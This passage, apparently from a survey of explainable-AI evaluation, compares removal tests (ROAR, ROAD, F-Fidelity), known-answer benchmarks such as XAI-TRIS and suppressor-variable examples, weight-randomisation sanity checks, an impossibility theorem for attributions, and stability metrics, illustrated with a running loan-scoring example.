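Their control experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, shows why they thought retraining was necessary. The network classified 76.7 per cent of intact images correctly. After they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information needed to classify the images therefore remained, yet a random ranking of pixels would have looked like an excellent explanation on the plain deletion test.

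Under ROAR, three popular methods did worse than random pixel selection. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, accuracy was 66.8 per cent for plain gradients, 68.2 for Integrated Gradients and 70.4 for Guided Backpropagation. It fell to 10.4 per cent for VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image.

These figures describe what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. For the lender whose applicants have both salary and savings or neither, a model retrained without salary loses no accuracy because it can use savings instead, whichever of the three formulas the original model followed. If the original model used salary alone, an attribution that ranked salary first would be faithful, but that ranking would not improve its ROAR score. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark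 for this reason, and *GANMEX* (2020) also describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the model being explained. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model too. When features are redundant, they expect accuracy to drop suddenly once the last of the interchangeable features is removed, so they test removing several different fractions of the pixels. Such a drop would show that the features are redundant in the data, but not which of them the original model used.

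The ROAR paper's own test on artificial data can illustrate the same difference. The test used a linear model with sixteen features, only four of which carried any signal about the label, and removed the other twelve first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining but held steady with it, which the paper treats as evidence that retraining correctly exposes a bad ranking. However, the formula for the data adds the same random noise, in different amounts, to all sixteen features. A linear model fitted to such data gives weight to the twelve features because they help it subtract the noise from the other four. Removing them therefore harms the original model, whereas a retrained model can cancel the noise using the remaining four alone. The test without retraining arguably showed correctly that the model relied on the twelve features, even though ROAR showed correctly that the data could be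 predicted without them.

ROAR is therefore suited to finding out which features a model of this kind needs to predict well. A lender could use it to decide which facts to stop collecting. It can't show whether the existing model relied on salary when it refused a particular applicant.

### Information in the shape of the mask

Retraining creates another problem, because the network can learn from the pattern of missing pixels. Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on the same side. A retrained network can classify the image from the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, and the good explanation gets a bad score.

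They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is the information the altered image contains about the class, which limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The evaluator wants to measure only the first term on the right, which is the information the remaining pixels provide about the class when the mask is already known. The second term is the information the mask alone provides about the class, and the third is what the mask would add for someone who already had the altered image. If the removed pixels all have one recognisable colour, anyone with the image can reconstruct the mask, so the third term is zero and the score includes all of the second.

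To see how much masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the CIFAR-10 masks alone. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with masks from one of the explanation methods. This may help explain why, in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), ROAR accuracy on CIFAR-10 didn't drop for three methods until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed.

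The leak also weakens ROAR's comparison with random rankings, because the retrained network may learn a lot about the class from a real explanation's mask but nothing from a random one. With a single replacement colour, the leak can only add information, which tends to raise accuracy. VarGrad's low accuracy on ImageNet is therefore hard to attribute to a leak, but a leak could partly explain the poor results for plain gradients. Rong and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10, so its size on ImageNet is uncertain.

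Their own method, Remove and Debias (ROAD), is designed to hide the mask. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four that share a side by 1/6 each and the four at the corners by 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

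With this replacement, the rankings of eight attribution methods were similar with and without retraining (a rank correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first), so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. Evaluating one method then took 33 seconds instead of about 65 minutes. Without retraining, ROAD also tests the original model, and so addresses the question that ROAR leaves open. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), on explaining classifiers of very large images, describes ROAD as a response to the fact that the shape of the removed region can improve a method's deletion score.

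When 90 per cent of the pixels are removed, ROAD's blend of neighbouring pixels is mostly a blur, which may be as unfamiliar to the model as a grey patch. On Food-101, a set of larger photographs, ROAD's rankings from removing the most important pixels first no longer agreed with those from removing the least important first, although grey replacement had produced some agreement. Rong and colleagues point out that the scores there were often very close, so small differences could change the order. ROAD also depends on neighbouring pixels resembling each other. The columns of a loan application don't have neighbours like this, so a lender would need some other way to predict a missing value from the rest.

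### Generated replacements

A generative model can fill a gap more realistically than a blend can. In Rong and colleagues' tests, generated pixels hid the mask better than any other replacement. However, the generator put new patterns on a dog's body and produced visible artefacts when too many pixels were missing. A change in the classifier's output could therefore come from the loss of the original pixels or from something the generator added.

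A generator can also restore masked content so well that the deletion removes very little. *Back to the Baseline* shows two masks for the same image, one made of random pixels and the other more structured. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, used the remaining pixels to restore the same content in both cases, and the two explanations received the same deletion score.

Generated pixels are unusable for some systems. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) evaluates heatmaps for detectors that rely on traces of AI generation, and filling a region with a diffusion model would add such a trace. The paper instead fills the region with pixels from a paired source image, but few applications have such pairs. In general, as Sarpong and Commey note, the evaluator must also verify the generator. With a sound generator, the test shows how the original model responds when the feature takes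 other plausible values, given the rest of the input. For an applicant with savings, a generator trained on the lender's data would restore the salary.

### Teaching a model to handle gaps

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani et al., 2024) keeps part of the retraining idea. It fine-tunes the original model (trains it a little further) on inputs with randomly chosen features missing. Because these features are chosen independently of the explanation, the explanation can't leak information into the training. The same fine-tuned model can be used to evaluate every explanation method, whereas ROAR needs new models for each.

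The evaluator then removes a random portion of the features that the explanation ranks highest, and measures how much less often the model is correct. The removal never exceeds the largest share of missing features used in fine-tuning. If that share is β, the input has d features and the explanation names s of them, the portion removed is

α⁺ = min(α, βd/s)

where α is the portion the evaluator originally wanted. Suppose an input has 1,000 features, fine-tuning removed up to 10 per cent of them, and the explanation names 400. The evaluator can then remove at most 100 features, a quarter of those named, even if α was a half.

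To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to reasonable explanations, so that they knew the correct order from best to worst. On a scale where −1 is the correct order and +1 its exact reverse, F-Fidelity scored −0.60 for heatmaps from the GradCAM method on CIFAR-100. Plain removal scored 0.81 and ROAR 0.99, so both ranked the noisier heatmaps higher. F-Fidelity got the order exactly right in the other three image comparisons. Removing random portions without fine-tuning did equally well in those three, so fine-tuning made a difference only for GradCAM on CIFAR-100. The test also covers only noisier and cleaner versions of the same explanation, and telling two different methods apart may be harder.

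Fine-tuning also changes the model, though less than training from scratch. F-Fidelity therefore shows which features matter to the fine-tuned model, which is similar to the original but not identical. An assurer who relies on it should check that the two models give the same outputs on ordinary inputs. Ideally, the assurer would also check that they do so for the same reasons, but that requires the same kind of test whose reliability is in question.

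*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this difficulty by testing the fine-tuned model itself. The paper reports that the language model RoBERTa was fine-tuned to accept missing words with no loss of performance on 16 datasets. If a developer deploys that model, the evaluator tests the same model that people use. The fine-tuning has to happen before deployment, so it doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished system.

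Correcting a finished system's outputs takes fewer resources than retraining it. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) applies a linear correction to the model's logits, the raw scores behind its class probabilities, to offset the distortion caused by missing features. According to the paper, this correction was sufficient in its experiments but may not be for some types of model.

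### Random removal as a control on tabular data

For tabular data, an evaluator can at least avoid impossible values and compare the explanation with a random ranking. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) did both for six models. Altering the five features that SHAP, a Shapley-based method, ranked highest changed the predicted probabilities by an average of 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. When every altered yes-or-no column was kept at 0 or 1, the changes were 19.3 and 5.9 points, so invalid values had not caused the gap.

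Individually valid values can still form an unfamiliar combination. If several columns record one category, altering them separately could put a shipment in two categories or in none. Random removal controls for this only if it makes inputs as unfamiliar as removing the top-ranked features does. An evaluator can check this by measuring the distance from each altered input in both sets to its nearest neighbours in the training data. If the inputs without the top-ranked features are much further away, some of the gap between the two results may be due to their unfamiliarity.

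## Tests in which the right explanation is known

A removal test evaluates an explanation indirectly, through changes in the output that can have other causes. An evaluator who constructs the test case can compare the explanation with the correct one. She might generate artificial data in which only certain features carry information about the label, plant a signal in real data and train a model to find it, or write the model's formula by hand.

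### Scoring against a known answer

Precision is the proportion of an explanation's named features that are correct, and recall is the proportion of all correct features that the explanation names. An attribution ranks every feature, so the evaluator must decide how many of the top-ranked features count as named. If she counts as many as there are correct features, precision and recall are equal, because both divide the number of correctly named features by the same total.

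In images, the right answer is usually a region. The pointing game checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside that region, and reports the share of images in which it does. Another score uses the whole attribution:

share inside = Σ|φᵢ| over the true region / Σ|φᵢ| over the whole image

These scores can disagree. The table compares two attributions for an image of six pixels, two of which form the true region.

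| Attribution | True pixels | Other pixels | Pointing game | Precision, top two | Share inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35, 0.05 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | hit | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30, 0.29 | 0.31, 0.05, 0.05, 0 | miss | 0.5 | 0.59 |

A wins the pointing game because of one high value, although most of its attribution is outside the correct region. The share also depends on the size of the region. Attribution spread evenly over this image would score 0.33, and A scores barely higher.

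In ordinary photographs, nobody knows which pixels are evidence for a class. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) work around this in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* by using mosaics of four photographs, two from the class being explained (the targets) and two from other classes. Positive attribution counts as true positive (tp) on the target photographs and false positive (fp) on the others. Negative attribution counts as false negative (fn) on the target photographs and true negative (tn) on the others. Precision is tp/(tp + fp), recall is tp/(tp + fn) and specificity is tn/(tn + fp), all computed from amounts of attribution instead of pixel counts.

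The mosaic method assumes that evidence for a class appears mainly in photographs of that class. One of the mosaics pairs Bernese mountain dogs with Greater Swiss mountain dogs, which have similar markings. If the model treats part of one breed as evidence for the other, a faithful explanation will show this and score lower as a result.

### Artificial images

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, avoided that uncertainty by generating the images. Each of their datasets has 40,000 grey images of 64 by 64 pixels, in which T-shaped or L-shaped figures made of four squares lie over a noisy background. The pixels of these figures are the right answer. There are four classification tasks:

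- In the linear task, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right.
- The multiplicative task uses the same positions, but the shapes scale the background instead of adding to it.
- In the moving-shape task, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the combination task, every image contains both shapes, and the class depends on whether they are both bright or both dark, or one of each.

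The background was independent noise at each pixel, smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other, or a photograph. Clark and colleagues trained up to three types of model on each task, adjusting the strength of the shapes until average accuracy reached at least 80 per cent. They then compared sixteen attribution methods with four controls that ignore the model: two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself.

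Besides precision and the share of attribution inside the true region, they used a score based on the earth mover's distance, the smallest total distance, weighted by amount, that attribution must move for all of it to lie in that region. The score therefore penalises attribution just outside a shape less than attribution in the far corner. Both this score and the share inside are lenient when a model uses only some of a shape's pixels.

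The results varied so much that Clark and colleagues declined to name a best method. Smoothed backgrounds lowered the scores in most cases. On those backgrounds, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the attribution methods in both the moving-shape and combination tasks. In the moving-shape task with smoothed backgrounds, two types of neural network classified 99.5 and 100 per cent of test images correctly, but their explanations scored very differently.

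Clark and colleagues advise caution about the moving-shape results because the task needed such a strong signal that the shapes stand out more than objects in real images usually do. This probably helps edge detectors. The share of attribution inside the shapes is also hard to compare across tasks. Before smoothing enlarges them, the two fixed shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels, so an even spread of attribution would score 0.125. The smaller moving shape covers 64 pixels, so an even spread would score 0.016.

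### Features that cancel noise

Smoothing the background makes the noise beside a shape similar to the noise under it. A background pixel can therefore help a model subtract the noise, as the twelve signal-free features did in the ROAR paper's artificial data. Statisticians call a feature a suppressor variable if it helps in this way but gives no information about the class on its own.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a small example. Its label z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its two features are

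x₁ = z + noise  
x₂ = the same noise

Suppose the noise is −3, −1, 1 or 3, each equally likely whatever the label. A model that uses only x₂ does no better than chance. The best model that uses only x₁ is right 62.5 per cent of the time, because only the values −4 and 4 determine the label. The linear model s = x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly, so it is always right, and it gives x₁ and x₂ weights of equal size.

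Suppose the label is +1 and the noise is −3, so that x₁ = −2, x₂ = −3 and s = 1. Different methods then give these attributions:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley, missing features set to their average of 0 | −2 | 3 |
| Shapley, missing features inferred from known ones | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Covariance of each feature with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the only feature that carries information about the label gets negative credit for the right answer, and the noise reading gets positive credit. The third row uses the known features to infer the missing ones. Knowing only x₂ = −3 leaves both labels equally likely, so the expected output is 0. Knowing only x₁ = −2 also gives an expected output of 0, because −2 could be 1 − 3 or −1 − 1. The expected output is 1 only when both features are known, so they share the credit.

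Wilming and colleagues derived similar results for normally distributed noise. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both Shapley versions gave importance to the suppressor, whose weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature, while the covariance method gave it none. Neural-network methods based on the same idea as the covariance method did well on the linear XAI-TRIS task but less well when the shapes moved.

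Setting x₂ to 0 changes the output from 1 to −2 and reverses the classification. A removal metric would therefore raise the score of any explanation that marks x₂ as important, instead of counting this as an error.

### Whether marking a suppressor is a mistake

Haufe and colleagues think it is, because people assume that an important feature is associated with the label. A doctor might reject a sound model for relying on a feature she knows is unrelated to the disease. An auditor might find that a hiring model gives weight to sex and infer that it treats sex as a sign of performance, when the model is removing the influence of sex from another feature.

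*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a diabetes test on patients who have eaten breakfast. In its simplified formula, average blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate intake, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. A reading of 129 is therefore typical of both a healthy patient with an intake of 110 and a diabetic patient with an intake of 10. A model given both glucose and intake should lower its estimate of the probability of diabetes when intake is high, so a high intake has a negative Shapley value. A reader could wrongly conclude from this that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

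Their alternative calculates each feature's importance while setting the others by a hypothetical intervention, instead of treating them as observations. Carbohydrate intake then gets no importance. The method requires a diagram of what causes what, which generally can't be worked out from data alone.

However, a model that computes x₁ − x₂ does use x₂. A developer who deleted the feature because its attribution was zero would see accuracy fall from 100 to 62.5 per cent. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues defend both kinds of attribution, each for its own purpose. They consider attributions that are true to the model the better choice for most explanations of AI systems.

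One of their examples is a handwritten model, s = a + 2b + 3c, in which every feature averages 0 and the input being explained is 1 for all three. Filling in missing features without regard to the known ones gives attributions of (1, 2, 3), which match the formula's coefficients. If b and c have a correlation of 0.8, inferring missing features from the known ones gives (1, 2.4, 2.6) instead. As with the loan model, knowing the formula doesn't determine which attribution is right.

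The two Shapley versions differ more sharply for a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. The version that matches the model's formula correctly gave body mass index zero importance. The version that infers missing features gave it some importance because it is correlated with features the model uses. This misdescribes the formula, but it could help an auditor notice that other features are standing in for a sensitive one the developer excluded.

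### A planted signal in real data

Chen and colleagues also planted a signal in gene activity data from leukaemia patients. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and created an artificial drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding noise. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick a few features from each correlated group, and ranked the genes by average Shapley value. A random ranking would place about four of those 40 genes in its top 100.

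Both Shapley versions beat random ranking, and the version that infers missing features found more of the planted genes at every position in the list. That version spreads credit to correlated genes that the model ignored, which helps a biologist looking for causes. The planted genes are the right answer about the data, but the model may have used correlated genes instead.

A stricter design can establish what the model uses. The evaluator labels images at random and adds a mark to each, such as a stamp in one corner, that matches its label. Nothing else predicts the label, so a model that does better than chance on new images must be using the mark.

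### What "correct" has to specify

Haufe and colleagues accept that the right explanation depends on what its user needs to know, which narrows the disagreement over suppressors. In the example, if the noise changes, x₁ and x₂ move together and the output stays the same. If someone edits only the recorded value of x₂, the output moves by the full amount of the edit. An explanation that assigns x₂ zero importance is therefore right about changes in the noise but wrong about edits to x₂ alone.

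A known-answer test has to specify whether the explanation is about the model or the process that produced the data, which change the explanation describes, and what happens to the other features when that change occurs. When a refusal letter tells an applicant to correct a clerical error, the relevant change is an edit to one entry, and a suppressor can matter a great deal.

Checking each feature's association with the label is not enough even for explanations of the data. In the XAI-TRIS combination task, each shape is bright in half of each class's images, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Clark and colleagues count these pixels as important because they used the shapes to define the classes. Martin and Haufe also concede that features can matter in combination without mattering alone.

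### Scrambling the model's weights

Sometimes an evaluator knows only that the right explanation must depend on the model. To test for this, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back, and measured how similar the attributions remained to the originals. A method whose attributions hardly change can't be describing what the network learned. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation produced much the same picture after the upper layers were randomized. The edge detector that did well on XAI-TRIS would fail this test because it doesn't use the model.

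*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) lists several research groups that found factors distorting the test's results. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the similarity may come from the task and not from the explanation method. For example, when the images are white digits on a black background, a method that multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value gives zero to every black pixel, whatever the weights, so the shape of the digit remains visible after the scrambling. Yona and Greenfeld used simple tasks of their own to show that some of the original conclusions may reflect the choice of task.

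Binder and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that scrambling the upper layers leaves the activity in the lower layers intact. Channels that are strongly active there will probably still contribute strongly to the output, so even a faithful explanation should partly resemble the original. They also show that noise scores well, because a method that returned new random numbers every time would change completely after scrambling, even though it describes nothing.

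These objections are strongest against using the test to rank methods. The test can still detect a method whose explanations don't depend on the model, if the evaluator has checked that the task doesn't cause the similarity.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on a family of attribution methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The limit concerns the common practice of using attributions to infer how the output would respond if one feature changed within some range around its current value. For example, an applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise her score.

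The theorem covers methods with two properties. A complete method produces attributions that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

Σφᵢ = s(x) − E[s(X)], with X drawn from the baseline

When a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a linear method, in this paper's sense, treats each function as if it stood alone. The theorem also requires a class of models that can fit any pattern of interest near the input and vary freely elsewhere, as reasonably large neural networks can. Some of the baseline must lie outside the range of interest, and the feature must vary continuously, so the theorem does not cover the loan model's yes-or-no features.

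Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises with income, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejection among models for which the alternative is true. Specificity is the lowest probability of non-rejection among models for which the null is true. The theorem states that, for every possible decision rule,

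sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity

The guaranteed true positive rate is never higher than the worst-case false positive rate. Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin makes the two rates equal.

Two models that use only income illustrate the proof. Both give a score of 0.2 at the baseline income of 0 and 0.7 at the applicant's income of 40,000. In one, the score rises steadily up to 40,000 and beyond. In the other, it reaches 0.9 at 30,000 and then falls, passing through 0.7 at 40,000. Any complete and linear method must give income an attribution of 0.5 in both cases, so no rule based on the attribution can determine whether more income would raise the score. Completeness, which made Shapley values attractive, forces the attribution to reflect the distant baseline.

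The guarantee covers the worst models in the class, which training might rarely produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ordinary networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks for each dataset and took twenty test examples. They varied each tested feature by up to 10 per cent of its range to measure how the model actually behaved. They then used the attributions to predict whether increasing the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

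All of these methods describe linear models correctly, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. A user can also query the model directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the user wants to detect an output change of at least 0.01 as the feature moves by up to 0.05. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, n random queries will detect such a change with probability 1 − 0.6ⁿ and give no false alarms. Five queries are enough for a 92 per cent chance of detection. Checking ten features together takes roughly 20,000 queries for a chance of over 90 per cent. When writing a refusal letter, it is therefore safer to recompute the score with a proposed correction than to infer the effect from a Shapley value.

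Attributions can also fail for simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports an impossibility result, under different assumptions, for simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features, which supports treating salary and savings as one group.

### From constructed models to real ones

A method that scores well on the T-shapes in XAI-TRIS may still fail on X-rays. Haufe and colleagues call such benchmarks partial validation, because no set of constructed cases can cover every realistic setting, and recommend combining them with theoretical analysis. They see counterexamples as a particular strength of the approach. The suppressor example, for instance, proves that some methods give importance to features unrelated to the label.

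Failures on a benchmark may not carry over to real data either. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark could be too strict and lead people to reject a method that suits its purpose. According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. The paper recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant field. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses one such dataset alongside XAI-TRIS. It consists of brain scans with artificial lesions added, so the background is real anatomy and the location of the lesion is known.

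A lender could do something similar by relabelling its applicants' records with a rule of its own and training its usual type of model on them. But Hedström and colleagues caution that the features known to determine the label may not be the ones the model uses. If salary and savings always occurred together in the records, for instance, the lender would have to query the trained model on applicants with only one of the two before using the rule to judge an explanation.

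## Stability and agreement of explanations

An evaluator who can't construct a test case with a known correct explanation can still compare explanations with one another. If a lender's software attributes the same refusal to income on Monday and to savings on Tuesday, the lender can't rely on its explanations, even if one of them is right.

"Stability" has several meanings in this literature. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes one definition that concerns similar inputs and another that concerns only small variations in unimportant features. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses the word for something closer to sufficiency: the probability that the prediction stays the same when a few more features join those the explanation names. Most other uses answer one of four questions:

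- Does a small change in the input change the explanation?
- Does running the method again change it?
- Does an equally accurate model have a different explanation?
- Do different methods explain the same model in the same way?

### Small changes in the input

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, credit Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola with the first metric of this kind, the local Lipschitz estimate. The evaluator makes copies of an input x with a little noise added, discards any copy x′ that the model puts in a different class, and takes the largest value of

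‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where φ is the attribution and the double bars stand for the length of a difference (the square root of the sum of squares, for example). Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed alongside infidelity, leaves out the division. It is the largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ for any x′ within a chosen distance of x. Lower is more stable on both metrics.

Both count any change in the explanation as instability, even if the model itself has changed its behaviour. Suppose a lender ignores savings and gives credit for income only from 20,000 a year upwards:

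s = 0.1 + 0.6·[income ≥ 20,000] + 0.3·record

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Of two applicants with good records, one earning 20,100 scores 1.0 and one earning 19,900 scores 0.4. Their attributions for income and record are (0.6, 0.3) and (0, 0.3). If the lender accepts everyone who scores above 0.35, the two applicants are in the same class, so the pair counts against the explanation even though both attributions are correct.

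Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should change where the model's behaviour changes. Their three relative stability metrics share a numerator, the proportional change in each feature's attribution, and differ in what they divide it by:

- Relative input stability (RIS) divides by the proportional change in the input.
- Relative representation stability (RRS) divides by the proportional change in the network's internal activations.
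- Relative output stability (ROS) divides by the change in the model's raw output scores.

Each of the three measures takes the largest ratio over the noisy copies, with a small minimum value for the denominator to prevent division by zero. Despite their names, they measure instability, so lower values are better. The table shows two of them applied to the income threshold, with the loan score as the raw output.

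| Incomes compared | Lipschitz ratio | RIS | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,100 and 19,900 | 0.003 | about 100 | 1.7 |
| 20,001 and 19,999 | 0.3 | about 10,000 | 1.7 |

As the two incomes approach the threshold, the Lipschitz ratio and RIS grow without limit, while ROS stays the same because the score jumps along with the explanation. The Lipschitz ratio also depends on units, so measuring income in thousands would make it 1,000 times larger.

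ROS can still penalise a correct explanation. Suppose a model takes salary and savings as amounts and uses only the larger. The gradient attributes the score to salary alone until savings overtake it, then to savings alone, although the score barely changes at the switch. Agarwal and colleagues designed RRS for models that reach the same output by a different route, since the change of route should be visible in the activations, but an outside auditor may not have access to them.

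The proportional numerator has its own drawback, because a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a rise from 0.3 to 0.6. This may explain why the metrics disagree in *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025), which ranked eight configurations of three methods on three datasets, with 1 as the best rank. LIME's average ranks were between 6.4 and 7.6 on the Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity, but between 2.7 and 3.4 on RIS. The paper's own method, also called VARSHAP, had average ranks of 1.7 to 3.3 on the first two metrics and 5.9 to 6.9 on RIS. It also produced the sparsest attributions, which probably have many values near zero.

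In Agarwal and colleagues' own tests on credit, bail and income data, no method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on average across the representation and output metrics. It averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which smooths out the changes that the metrics measure.

An explanation that never changes gets a perfect score on all of these metrics, because the numerator is always zero. Dividing by the change in the model's output allows the explanation to change sharply when the output does, but doesn't penalise it for staying the same. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, therefore count an explanation as high-quality only if it is faithful, stable and plausible to people. A quick check is to compare explanations for unrelated applicants as well as for near neighbours, since useful explanations should usually differ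 more between unrelated applicants.

### Repeated runs

Many methods use random sampling, so running them again on the same model and input can change the result. The loan model makes the size of this error easy to derive. Salary adds 0.6 if it comes before savings and 0 if it comes after, so each random order gives a figure 0.3 above or below its true Shapley value of 0.3. The standard error of an average over n orders is

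SE = 0.3/√n

That is 0.03 after 100 orders and 0.006 after 2,500. Cutting the error to a fifth takes 25 times as many orders.

The ranking is less stable. Record adds 0.3 in every order, so its estimate has no error. The errors for salary and savings are exact opposites, because one of the two always gets the 0.6. If a run puts salary at 0.33, it puts savings at 0.27, with record in between. The next run may reverse them. Larger samples don't help, because the true values are tied. Salary and savings are exactly equal in about 8 per cent of runs with 100 orders and in under 2 per cent of runs with 2,500. In all other runs, one of them ranks first and the other last, at random.

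In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in attributions that explain a model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. They combined several attribution methods with two ways of estimating uncertainty on a wine dataset with eleven features. SHAP had the best relative input stability, at 4.5 and 4.9, compared with 24 to 46 for the gradient-based methods and the related LRP. Yet when they repeated the calculation with other random seeds, the rank correlation between SHAP's attributions was only 0.005 and 0.014. The correlation was about 0.12 for LIME and at least 0.96 for the other methods.

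Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional, was still 0.96 for SHAP. This is probably because it spread importance almost evenly. The entropy of its attributions was about 2.38, close to the 2.40 of a perfectly even spread over eleven features. When attributions are this even, small errors can reorder the features without changing the values much. LIME's attributions were nearly as even but had the worst input stability, so evenness doesn't fully explain the good input stability.

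*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs on a fixed model produced substantially different explanations, even for high-confidence predictions. The paper also warns that a standard deviation across runs doesn't establish whether the variation is substantial. The loan example supports this because an error of 0.006 looks negligible, but chance still determines which feature ranks first. For refusal letters, the share of runs in which each factor appears in the list of reasons would be more useful.

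Some methods avoid the problem. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports no variation across ten runs of TreeSHAP, an exact method for tree-based models, on the same input. For the loan model, pairing each sampled order with its reverse also removes the error, because salary precedes savings in exactly one of the two. Fixing the random seed makes the software print the same numbers every time, but does not make them more accurate.

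### Equally accurate models

The lender whose past applicants had either both a salary and savings or neither could fit three formulas equally well. For an applicant with all three features, the attributions for salary, savings and record are:

| Formula uses | One at a time | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| the larger of salary and savings | (0, 0, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) |
| salary alone | (0.6, 0, 0.3) | (0.6, 0, 0.3) |
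| the smaller of salary and savings | (0.6, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) |

Each row correctly describes its own formula, so differences between rows are not errors in the explanations. Formulas with the same explanation can also behave differently. The first and last formulas have the same Shapley values, but losing a salary leaves the applicant's output unchanged under one and lowers it by 0.6 under the other.

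*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) tests whether differences between explanations reflect differences between models. Metamorphic testing is used when a program's correct output is unknown, and checks whether outputs change together in the expected way. A Rashomon set is a group of models with nearly equal accuracy.

Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose squared error was within 15 per cent of the best. That left 16 models of California house prices and 27 of wine quality. They explained each model's predictions with SHAP and LIME, changed one feature at a time on 50 test inputs, and checked whether five expected relations held. The table gives the percentage of violations.

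| Expected relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature moves the prediction more than the bottom one | 6 | 6 | 26 | 20 |
| Models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Models with different top features are each more sensitive to their own | 76 | 72 | 66 | too few cases |
| Features with very low attributions have no material effect | 33 | 30 | 28 | 26 |
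| The top two features move the prediction in proportion to their attributions | 51 | 33 | 70 | 69 |

Spieker and colleagues also ran the checks on random attributions, which had a rank correlation of about 0 with the sizes of the resulting changes in the prediction. For SHAP and LIME, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.71 on the housing data and 0.29 and 0.31 on the wine data. All the features that random attributions marked as irrelevant had a material effect. The SHAP and LIME explanations therefore carry information, though much less on the wine data, where the features are correlated.

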